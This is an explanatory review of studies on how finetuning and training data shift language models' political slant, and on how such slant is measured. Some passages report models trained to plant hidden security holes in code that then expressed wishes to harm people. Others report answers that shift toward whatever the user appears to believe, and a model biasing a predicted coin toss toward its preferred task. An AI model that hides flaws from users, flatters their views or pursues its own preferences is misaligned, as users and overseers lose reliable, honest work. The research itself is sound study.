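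Before any new training, the models strongly preferred left-wing users. Across the four models in the main study, left-wing users arguing for a progressive answer won adoption 80.1% of the time, while radical-right users arguing for the same answer managed 45.9%. For conservative answers the figures were 37.0% and 10.8%. To compare the retrained models, Elbouanani and colleagues calculated

gap = P(adoption | left-wing user) − P(adoption | right-wing user)

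after adjusting for the position defended, the distance between the user's view and the model's starting view, and the user's apparent competence and style. A positive gap means that the model is more receptive to left-wing users. The results, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model | Before training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
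| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

The experiment gives good evidence that Grokipedia removed the preference for left-wing users in both models. In the smaller model, the unadjusted adoption rates became highest for right-wing users, especially those on the radical right. But the adjusted gap was −1.2 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +1.0), which is so close to zero that it is only weak evidence of a preference for the right.

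The Wikipedia column shows that training the larger model on Wikipedia alone cut the gap by 5.7 points, about 40% of the 14.2-point fall under Grokipedia. Training on any large amount of encyclopedia prose may make a model less ready to side with left-wing users, or Wikipedia's political articles may be closer to the centre than the model was. Either way, comparing the model only before and after Grokipedia training would have made the whole fall look like an effect of Grokipedia's slant. The difference between the two encyclopedias' effects is the better estimate of the slant's effect, at 8.5 points for the larger model and 14.4 for the smaller one.

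These numbers measure receptiveness, which is related to stance but not the same. A model could become more willing to grant a conservative user's argument and still give progressive answers to plain questions. The training also came after Qwen's developers had turned the models into assistants, so no later stage of training could have undone its effects. Elbouanani and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between questions but not between training runs. They also warn against treating their Grokipedia model as a copy of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

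Still, one pass of training on a differently slanted encyclopedia changed whose arguments Qwen3 accepted, even though it had already been trained on a vast amount of English text about politics. This weakens the objection to the Chinese results that a language model picks up a slant only when it has little other training data on the subject.

### Would a subculture's writing have the same effect?

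Chinese state media probably has more influence on models because it is plentiful, it repeats the same phrases, and models trained mainly on English have little other Chinese text in their training data. The writing of ideological subcultures shares these features to varying degrees.

All three fall far short on volume. The seven manosphere forums counted in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* would make up about 0.005% of a large English web corpus, by the rough calculation given earlier. State-coordinated media makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, about 300 times that share. The manosphere forums do have plenty of text for a finetuning experiment, with nearly five times as many tokens as Elbouanani and colleagues took from either encyclopedia.

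Like state media, the subcultures supply a larger share of the text on some subjects than of the training data as a whole, but only where the subject is narrow. Traditionalist Catholics probably write much of the text that uses the term "Novus Ordo" but little of the text about Catholicism, since parishes, dioceses, newspapers and encyclopedias all write about the Church. Effective accelerationism is so recent that it has probably produced the least text of the three subcultures, and there is a very large amount of other writing on its favourite subject, the regulation of AI.

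One-sided writing has more effect when its phrasing is consistent, because a model learns a sentence better each time it appears in the training data. In China, the state can give many newspapers the same script. The manosphere has no central office to write scripts, and its factions disagree about what men should do. But they share a vocabulary and many explanations, so the same account of why a wife filed for divorce may appear in thousands of threads in slightly different words.

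Traditionalist Catholics might come closest to the consistency of state media, because they quote the same papal documents, catechisms and prayers, some of which have kept their wording for centuries. But other Catholics and historians quote these texts too, so repetition would teach a model the words of a papal decree more reliably than the traditionalist reading of it. Accelerationists are the least consistent. Land, the left-wing manifesto and the founders of e/acc use "acceleration" for incompatible programmes, so a model trained on all of them would not learn a settled political meaning for the word. A corpus limited to e/acc would be more uniform, since its writers share a founding document and several slogans.

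The language condition applies least well to these communities. They write mostly in English (the German manosphere is one exception), and English training data contains the most disagreement. A question in Chinese about the Communist Party steers the model towards what Chinese-language authors tend to write, but a question in plain English about dating steers it towards what appears in magazines, advice columns, psychology textbooks and posts by millions of ordinary forum users, with manosphere writers as a small minority.

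Distinctive jargon may work partly like a separate language. This is an inference from how next-token prediction works, and nobody appears to have tested it on these communities. The term "Novus Ordo" makes criticism of the reformed Mass more likely to follow, and the manosphere's term "sexual market value" may similarly steer a model towards what a manosphere author would write next. The Chinese slant fits this idea, since it spread most strongly where languages share tokens.

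An experiment with prompts gives some indirect support. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten language models on ten contentious subjects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They varied each question's terms, the premises it took for granted and what it revealed about the user's politics. Across models, the framing moved answers towards the position the question conveyed, in both multiple-choice and open-ended replies. For example, a question about "pro-life" laws and one about "anti-abortion" laws could draw different answers even if both were about the same law.

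This shows that a few loaded words can change a model's answer, as the idea about jargon requires, but not why they do. The words may lead the model to draw on the training text where they appeared, or the model may have learned in post-training to give answers that please whoever seems to be asking. The second explanation would hold even if the training data contained no writing from one-sided communities. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding manosphere text to the training data. If manosphere terms in a question then shifted the model's answers more, but its responses to other groups' terms did not change, the training text would be the more likely cause.

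If jargon does work like a language, the effect on users would depend on how they ask. Someone who asks whether "hypergamy" explains rising divorce rates would probably get an answer that reflects the manosphere's assumptions, while someone who asks why divorce rates rose would mostly get the wider web's answer. The first user may already hold the community's views, so the slant would tend to confirm opinions more than spread them. The Wikipedia and Grokipedia experiment is a reason for caution, though, because encyclopedia articles contain almost no special jargon and still changed how the model treated different users in ordinary English debates.

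### What nobody seems to have tested

The obvious experiment is to train one copy of a model on a subculture's writing and another on an equal amount of writing by people who discuss the same subjects without sharing its premises. Much of the material needed to do this for the manosphere already exists. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* compares posts from forums and subreddits in the manosphere's main branches with Reddit discussions of similar subjects, which may reflect more mainstream views of women and relationships. Its dataset also includes "Female Dating Strategy", a women-led community analogous to The Red Pill. Training a third copy on that community's posts would help to show how much of any change comes from cynical talk about dating in general and how much from the manosphere's view of women.

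The comparison text is harder to choose for the other two. Diocesan newspapers and parish blogs cover many of the same subjects as traditionalist Catholic writing, but an essay on the history of the liturgy may have no close counterpart in them. For e/acc, a fair match might be technology commentary by writers who are equally enthusiastic about AI but accept that governments should regulate it. Matching is easier for encyclopedias, which have articles with the same titles.

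Every copy would then go through the same post-training, since a slant that disappears at that stage matters little to users. The researchers would ask each copy about subjects in the added text and subjects absent from it, in plain words and in the community's jargon. Neither the Chinese experiment nor the encyclopedia one did all of this. Waight and colleagues included post-training but asked about the same institutions and leaders that their articles described. Elbouanani and colleagues asked a wide range of political questions but did no further post-training. Other experiments have found that finetuning on a narrow set of questions can shift answers to unrelated ones, but training on questions and answers differs from training on blog posts.

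Even a good version of this experiment would still have the distortion that comes with continued pretraining. Avoiding it would require pretraining models from scratch with and without a community's writing. Researchers have done this at a modest scale with writing about AI, but apparently not with the writing of any of these three communities. If the writing were kept at its true share of the training data, near 0.005%, its effect on answers to plain questions might well be too small to measure. Researchers would also need several runs of each version to distinguish that effect from the ordinary differences between two models trained on the same data.

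## Why does writing on one subject shift a model's opinions on others?

A writer who argues for the Latin Mass is more likely than most writers to argue for traditional gender roles. The first opinion doesn't entail the second, but the same people tend to hold both, so both tend to appear on the same blogs. A language model can use this correlation to predict text, which may be why training a model on one subject sometimes changes its answers on another.

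### Guessing who is writing

Suppose that every passage comes from one of several types of author. The probability of the next token is then a sum over those types:

p(next token | text so far) = Σₐ p(a | text so far) × p(next token | a, text so far)

Here a is a type of author. The first factor, its weight, is how likely it is that this type of author wrote the text so far. The second is how likely this type of author is to write the token next.

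Take some made-up figures. Before any clue appears, traditionalist Catholics have a weight of 2%. Then the text uses the phrase "Novus Ordo", which is ten times likelier in their writing than in anyone else's. By Bayes' rule, their new weight is

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.17

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability that the author is a traditionalist to 67%. If 90% of traditionalists and 30% of other authors would go on to defend traditional gender roles, the probability that this author will do so starts at 31%, rises to 40% after the first clue and reaches 70% after the second, though neither clue had anything to do with men and women.

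This is an idealisation, because a neural network doesn't contain a list of authors, but there are reasons to expect something like it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that a model can learn to infer the hidden source of a text when its training data is a mixture of simple statistical sources. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues argue that next-token training itself leads models to adapt to context in this way, and they confirm their predictions on synthetic data. Real blogs are much messier than the data in either paper.

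So far the clues affect only one document, and the next one starts again at 2%. Training can change the 2% itself. If a model did have explicit author weights, each training document would push the weight of type a up or down in proportion to

p(a | whole document) − p(a)

An essay that is unmistakably traditionalist raises the weight by 0.98 units, and every other document lowers it by 0.02. If 2% of the documents are traditionalist, these changes cancel out. But if someone finetunes the model on traditionalist essays alone, the weight climbs towards 100%. The model would then give more traditionalist answers on every subject where traditionalists differ from other people, including subjects that the essays never mention.

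### From economics to crime and music

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports the fullest test of this with political opinions. The paper uses the term *ideological generalisation* for the spread of a slant from a narrow training subject to unrelated ones.

Graham and colleagues started with 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered each question from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. On the tax base, Claude warned in the right-leaning answer that taxing capital drives investment away, and stressed in the left-leaning one that capital belongs mostly to people at the top. All the answers are in dry academic prose. The instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war subjects, and every set of answers passed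 OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then finetuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

To measure the results, they asked the models about other subjects and had a judge model score each answer from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The shift on a subject is

Δ = average score after finetuning − average score before

*Breadth* is the range of subjects that were absent from training and on which Δ differs significantly from zero. A negative Δ means a move to the right.

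| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of ten subjects | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning models moved in opposite directions on all ten subjects. The balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right, perhaps because GPT-4.1 started to the left of a balanced economist. Compared with the balanced model, the slant shifted opinions by about 0.15 to the right or 0.25 to the left.

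The pattern doesn't depend on the judge, since it also appeared in a separate test where the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to 159 questions. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% after training on right-leaning economics writing, 59% after balanced economics writing and 86% after left-leaning economics writing.

*Amplification* is how much further finetuning moves a model than examples in a prompt do. As a few-shot baseline, Graham and colleagues showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this worked nearly as well as finetuning (−0.21 against −0.26 for the right-leaning answers). On other subjects, left-leaning examples moved the model by between 0.13 and 0.19, most of the effect of finetuning. But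 right-leaning examples there had an average effect of about −0.01, and on criminal justice they moved the model slightly to the left.

Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting shows the direction in which finetuning will push a model. That holds for their left-leaning economics answers but hardly for the right-leaning ones. The right-leaning result is also a problem for the author-inference account, because five right-leaning answers in a prompt should be good evidence of a right-leaning author, and the model should then give right-leaning answers about crime too. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's post-training makes GPT-4.1 less likely to give right-leaning answers on sensitive subjects, and that finetuning weakens this effect while a prompt does not.

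The most alarming results come from 170 prompts designed to draw out extreme views, half far-right and half far-left. A judge scored how extreme each answer was, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

| Training set | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
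| Right-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced economics, chatbot tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 |

After finetuning on right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1 attributed racial disparities mainly to "acquired skills and preferences". But balanced economics raised the far-right score just as much, so the right-leaning slant can't explain that rise. Finetuning on any academic economics seems to make the model less guarded. The slant had a clearer effect when the same arguments were in an ordinary chatbot's tone. Each model then became more extreme mainly on the side its training text favored.

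The music sets are further from politics. They contain 100 casual questions, such as which song suits a long drive. The answers in one set express a preference for country music, and those in the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set mentions parties, politicians or policies. Yet the country-music model had the highest far-right score in the table. On the Political Compass Test, it moved from −8.4 to +3.4 on the economic axis, where positive scores are right-wing, and from −8.1 to +6.1 on the social axis, where they are authoritarian. The answers did express some attitudes besides musical taste. One, for example, recommended songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy" for children.

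A model trained on a classical-music snob's answers expressed more mixed views, right-leaning on transgender people but somewhat left-leaning on the environment. This fits the author-inference account quite well, since opinionated music professors differ in their politics.

Writing style alone may be enough to shift a model's opinions. A post on an online forum describes a smaller experiment in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an old essay on evolution to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. The content stayed almost entirely non-political, but GPT-4.1 became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test after finetuning on the rewritten text. The shift was smaller when half of the text kept its original style. This is an informal result based on one questionnaire, and the change may have come from some other trace that GPT-4o-mini left in the text rather than from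 the tweet style.

Graham and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, and found smaller shifts of −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning. Balanced economics answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning ones did, so the judge's scores don't show that the right-leaning slant itself pushed this model right. On the forced-choice test, however, the three versions do fall in the expected order.

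Graham and colleagues also retrained GPT-4.1 on the economics answers mixed with an equal number of generic answers on subjects such as programming. The left-leaning shift fell by half, to +0.10, but remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift nearly vanished, at −0.02, and remained significant on only two. They suggest that a slant is easier to dilute when it runs against GPT-4.1's own leftward lean.

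### From a late bus to a belief

Political opinions are hard to use as a test of the theory because researchers must decide which ones belong together. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took their predictions from psychology instead. In Aaron Beck's model of the mind, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope.

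Wu and colleagues trained ten open models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on brief first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each training set contained about 343 reactions reflecting one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief. The models then answered a questionnaire written by clinicians that offers six replies to each question, one for each belief. The main results cover the five kinds of response that the models had not been trained to give, such as explanations of why something happened.

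Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the model, and the increase appeared in all five kinds of response.

Wu and colleagues designed the test to distinguish three explanations. If the models had only learned associations between words, their other answers should have changed in no particular direction. If they had only become gloomier, all three negative beliefs should have risen together. If they had acquired the trained belief, it should have risen most. Tone mattered, but among replies with the right tone, the models chose the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split between the three. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised "worthless" more than "unlovable" itself. Clinicians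 also tended to confuse these two.

The training also changed behaviour outside the questionnaire. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions output "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on "capable" ones.

In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, however, most of the shift did not depend on the situation described in the question. The model had become more likely to give that kind of reply in almost any situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the model's general preference for each reply, the shift fell to 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief. A change in default author weights would produce this result, but so would a general preference for certain sentences.

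The reactions resemble forum posts more closely than economics answers do, because a manosphere user who describes a bad date also gives a personal reaction without stating the belief behind it. But Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, not politics, and the size of the shift depended on how they presented the sentences.

### Personas and rival explanations

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the author-inference account to chatbots. In their view, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many *personas*, the kinds of author or speaker whose text it might be predicting. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict that training on a new question and answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question.

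Their main evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For instance, models trained to put security holes in code without telling the user have gone on to express a wish to harm people. This largely disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code. This is the best evidence that the implied author matters, because the code is the same but writing it on request is no longer a sign of malice. Graham and colleagues did not run the equivalent test on their economics answers.

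Measurements of a model's internal activity support the same conclusion. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, process identical responses twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated domains. Ordinary finetuning on bad examples led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf blocked the shared pattern of activity throughout finetuning, the rate fell to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the shared pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without becoming more broadly misaligned.

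Nadaf's own attempt to repeat the insecure-code comparison was less favourable to the theory. Under the theory, code presented as teaching material should have done less harm, but it led to misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%). Only a more sensitive measurement, of the direction of the first training step, showed the expected difference.

A rival explanation is that opinions on different subjects share parts of the network, so training a model on one subject shifts its opinions on the others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared left-trained and right-trained copies of four models on six subjects. About 4% of the neurons examined differed between the copies on every subject. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the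 original moved its answers to the right on all subjects. Freezing them during finetuning reduced the spread from one subject to others by about 20%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

The shared-neuron and persona explanations are compatible, since the shared neurons might represent the type of author. Another version of the shared-neuron explanation doesn't involve authors. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so features overlap, and strengthening one can also strengthen others that overlap with it. Which opinions shift would then depend on how the network happens to store ideas. But the overlaps may follow correlations in the training text, in which case this explanation and the persona explanation would often make the same predictions.

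Word association also explains some of the shift. Graham and colleagues asked their models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original GPT-4.1 and 42% for models trained on left-leaning economics. Conservatives presumably don't turn right more often than other people, so author inference can't easily explain this. The models seem to connect the political and directional meanings of "right". The effect is small, and it is hard to see how this association could produce opinions about prisons.

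*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) gives the clearest example of author inference failing. Terry finetuned one copy of a Qwen model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Author inference would have made the Southern copy more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but both changed in similar ways. They supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion.

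Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having. Both models also became less coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful finetuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, and something similar may have happened here. The training answers were also poor clues to a character, because each was only a team name and no one person would have about a hundred favourite teams. Graham and colleagues' music answers, by contrast, gave reasons and had a recognisable voice.

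Together, the experiments support author inference as one cause among several. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that finetuning only reweights a model's hypotheses about who is writing. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss that would decide the model's next task. It predicted the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave heads and tails about equal odds. If post-training had changed only the Assistant's character, it shouldn't have affected how the model predicted a coin toss in the user's message.

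### Would it happen in pretraining?

In all these experiments, the finetuning data contained little except slanted text. Graham and colleagues' economics set has perhaps 30,000 words, a tiny fraction of the number in the manosphere's forums, but it made up all the finetuning data. By contrast, the forums would make up an estimated 0.005% or so of a large web corpus, as calculated earlier.

Under the formula for author weights, finetuning on one kind of author pushes that author's weight towards 100%, while pretraining on a mixture leaves it near the author's share of the text. At a weight of 0.005%, even if every manosphere writer gave one answer to a question and everyone else gave the opposite, the probability of the manosphere answer would be only 0.005%. Pretraining also trains the model to tell communities apart, so it can learn how manosphere authors write without writing like them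 elsewhere.

Finetuning and pretraining also use different kinds of text. Most of these experiments trained a finished chatbot on answers in its own voice, often written by another AI, whereas pretraining uses essays and forum threads written by people. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether human writing can have the same effect. They identified internal features that cause misaligned answers in four open models, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects.

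Finetuning on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. Vetter and colleagues added a suitable question to each document and cleaned up its text, but the rate of misaligned answers peaked at 4.6%, in a run where about a third of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Finetuning on these pairs raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with far fewer incoherent answers. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, the rate was 10.4% with these pairs and 4.0% with similar pairs based on random documents, so the documents' content made a difference once it was rewritten as questions and answers.

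Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the persona already exists after pretraining and that finetuning attaches it to the Assistant. If so, training on a blog post would be a poor way to change a chatbot's default answers, because nothing in the post suggests that the Assistant is speaking. Their experiment doesn't show whether the question-and-answer form or the AI's phrasing was responsible. It also measured malice, and a courteous essay could change a model's politics without making it malicious.

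Political slant seems to spread from one subject to another when models are trained on human writing, at least in question-and-answer form. Graham and colleagues finetuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on 147 questions and answers published by right-leaning American think tanks, and another on 92 from left-leaning ones. The first copy's answers shifted by −0.07 on average, and the second's by +0.11. The right-leaning set was mostly about taxes, yet it shifted answers on the environment by −0.14. Ordinary news articles had an effect in the Chinese state-media experiment, but its questions were about the subjects the articles covered, so it didn't test whether slant spreads to other subjects.

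The finetuning results would carry over to a subculture's blogs only if the community wrote a substantial share of the text on some subject that users ask about. Suppose traditionalists write 20% of the text on why Mass attendance fell, and 90% of their text blames the reformed rite, compared with 20% of everyone else's. Then 34% of all text on the subject would blame the rite, instead of 20%. The same calculation gives almost no change on border policy, where traditionalists write a negligible share of the text. Wu and colleagues' results support the earlier suggestion that a community's share of the text on a subject matters more than its share of the whole corpus. Replacing some of the training reactions with ones written from a different belief weakened the effect more than replacing them with neutral ones. So other essays on divorce probably dilute the influence of a manosphere essay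 on divorce more than the same amount of computer code does.

The writing would also have to be recognisable as the work of one type of author. Traditionalist Catholic writing probably meets this condition best, because its writers' views on many subjects go together. Accelerationist writing meets it worst, because it comes from opposed factions. Covering several subjects may also help. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad training data did more general damage when spread over four domains than adding up the separate effects would predict, perhaps because a fault that appears across subjects is stronger evidence about an author than one confined to a single subject.

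Finally, the Assistant would have to take on some of that author's traits and keep them through post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished chatbot. So post-training doesn't erase the personas that a community's writing helps create, but the chatbot won't necessarily adopt one of them by default.

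If author inference is the main cause, a subculture's writing at its natural share of the web should mostly affect a model's opinions on subjects the community writes about a lot. A shift in worldview would probably require training that concentrates the writing or connects it to the Assistant, such as using it heavily in midtraining or finetuning a chatbot on it.

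## How can one tell whether a model holds a view or only imitates it?

When a model defends the Latin Mass on request, that is weak evidence of what it says by default, so researchers need other tests. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's ideology by its behaviour, as a fairly stable pattern of positions across repeated questions, and makes no claim about inner beliefs. On a definition of this kind, a model holds a view to the extent that it gives the view by default, keeps it when the wording or the user changes, relies on it in tasks that don't mention it, and defends it when challenged. If the view appears only when the prompt calls for it, the model is imitating. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and the simplest tests check only whether the model gives the view by default.

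### Questionnaires

Each proposition in the Political Compass Test, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test and found that ten used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, five of the ten models they tested gave at most one valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of the invalid answers, 95% stressed that an AI can't express opinions and 63% argued both sides. So forcing a choice often produced answers the models would not normally have given.

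The answers also changed with trivial rewording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" on the proposition, but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, its position on the compass varied by more than the distance between the test website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition. This suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with a statement, regardless of its politics.

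These models are now old, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later ones might well be more stable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the test because it makes large comparisons easy and because other questionnaires tend to place models on the same side. This defence is reasonable for comparing two copies of one model, since the test's faults affect both, but weaker for determining where a model stands. The test also has no questions about subculture concerns such as hypergamy or the reform of the Mass.

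Repetition makes a questionnaire sturdier. To compare models with their training data, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. Combining these with 12 prompt templates gives 72 wordings, and the researchers sampled 30 answers to each, or 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model m on policy p is

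Stance(p, m) = (1 / |Jₚ|) × Σⱼ aₚⱼ × rₘⱼ

Here Jₚ is the set of statements relevant to the policy that the model answered, and |Jₚ| is their number. The value of aₚⱼ is +1 if agreeing with statement j supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The model's response, rₘⱼ, ranges from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement.

Suppose a model agrees with free childcare in 75% of its answers and disagrees in the rest, so r is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Agreement supports a larger welfare state, so a is +1 and the statement contributes +0.5. If r is −0.7 for a statement calling for benefit cuts, that statement contributes +0.7, because a is −1. The model's stance over the two statements is the average of these contributions, +0.6.

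The two reversed versions of each statement guard against a model that agrees with everything. Such a model would contradict itself by agreeing with all six versions, and if agreement with a reversed version counts as disagreement, r would be (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33, instead of 1.

A score near zero is harder to interpret. The model may waver on every statement, or it may firmly support half of a policy's measures and firmly oppose the other half. It may also be bad at following instructions, which is common in base models. Pythia, for example, gave many invalid answers and had no significant stance on four of the eight policies. Researchers studying pretraining could therefore mistake a base model's failure to answer the questionnaire properly for neutrality. Even 2,160 consistent answers show only how a model replies when asked for an opinion.

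### Judges that lean

Free-text answers are closer to what users see, but another language model usually has to score them. This works well when the answers are clear. When Röttger and colleagues told models to take a definite side, GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators on 199 or 200 of 200 answers.

Vaguer answers are harder to score. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three judge models with human ratings of 100 answers and found a correlation of only 0.63. Those answers came from the condition where the judges disagreed most. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 on 200 answers, but their judges still put about a fifth of the answers on a different side than the human raters did.

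Judges also have political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from different parts of the political range and tested them on one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced answer. On a scale where positive means left, their scores averaged +50.1 for the left-leaning answer, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and +15.5 for the balanced one. The judges agreed closely on the balanced answer, so averaging their scores did not remove the lean. However, the balanced answer may itself have leaned slightly left.

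A constant lean is harmless in a before-and-after comparison. If a judge adds b to every score, the measured shift is

(after + b) − (before + b) = after − before

The judge's lean doesn't cancel out if training also changes the model's style and the judge reacts to that. For example, a judge might treat the phrase "Novus Ordo" as a sign of conservatism even in a neutral sentence. Average shifts are more dependable than counts of answers that change sides. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced their panel with a single judge, the average effects differed by only 0.09 points on a five-point scale, but the share of open-weight models' written answers that changed sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the judge.

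Judges favouring their own answers may be a smaller problem. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Google's Gemini rated its own answers even-handed slightly less often than two other judges did.

The main risk with a subculture is that a judge rating answers as politically left or right will miss one of the community's premises, such as hypergamy in otherwise moderate advice about divorce. The scoring instructions would need to list those premises and have the judge check whether the answer presents any of them as fact.

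### Whose arguments the model accepts

A model that gives no opinion when asked may still show one in how it responds to other people's arguments. Elbouanani and colleagues designed the debates in their Grokipedia experiment to measure this. Before each debate, the model responds to the proposition alone, which gives its starting stance. After each of the five turns, judge models record the model's stance and, separately, whether its reply challenges, qualifies, accepts or amplifies the user's argument. The distinction matters because a model can accept an argument without changing its stance.

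In this method, users with opposing politics defend the same conclusions for different reasons, so it can detect a preference for a community's way of reasoning even when the community's conclusions are commonplace. Across the four models studied, left-wing users' arguments were accepted 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments after statistical adjustment.

To test whether the model simply agrees with whoever is speaking, Elbouanani and colleagues rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org and gave the model both sides in one conversation, so it couldn't agree with everyone. It preferred left-wing participants in 61% of eligible comparisons and right-wing ones in 33%. The left-wing participants may have argued better, but the model's preferences matched the human voters' choice of winner only 57% of the time.

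In the controlled debates, pressure raised acceptance of arguments for conservative conclusions from 7% after the first turn to 27% after the fifth. The first turn is therefore a better guide to what a model was already inclined to accept, and the later turns show how easily it yields to pressure.

### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

*Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study of loaded questions, directly measures how much models imitate the user. The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data and used neutral questions from national election surveys as a baseline. They described the user with 2,700 profiles that combined ideology, race, gender, age and education.

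Users' stated ideology affected the models' answers far more than their race, gender, age or education, which had small and inconsistent effects. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, with the other models in between. These results give little support to the prediction that models would adapt to demographic clues.

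Opposing terms for the same thing moved answers by 0.74 points on average, and opposing premises moved them by 1.14. Changing only the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The premise figure should be read cautiously because the multiple-choice statements on the two sides make different claims. A model can consistently agree that migrants strain public services and that they help the economy grow, but the scoring would count this as a shift.

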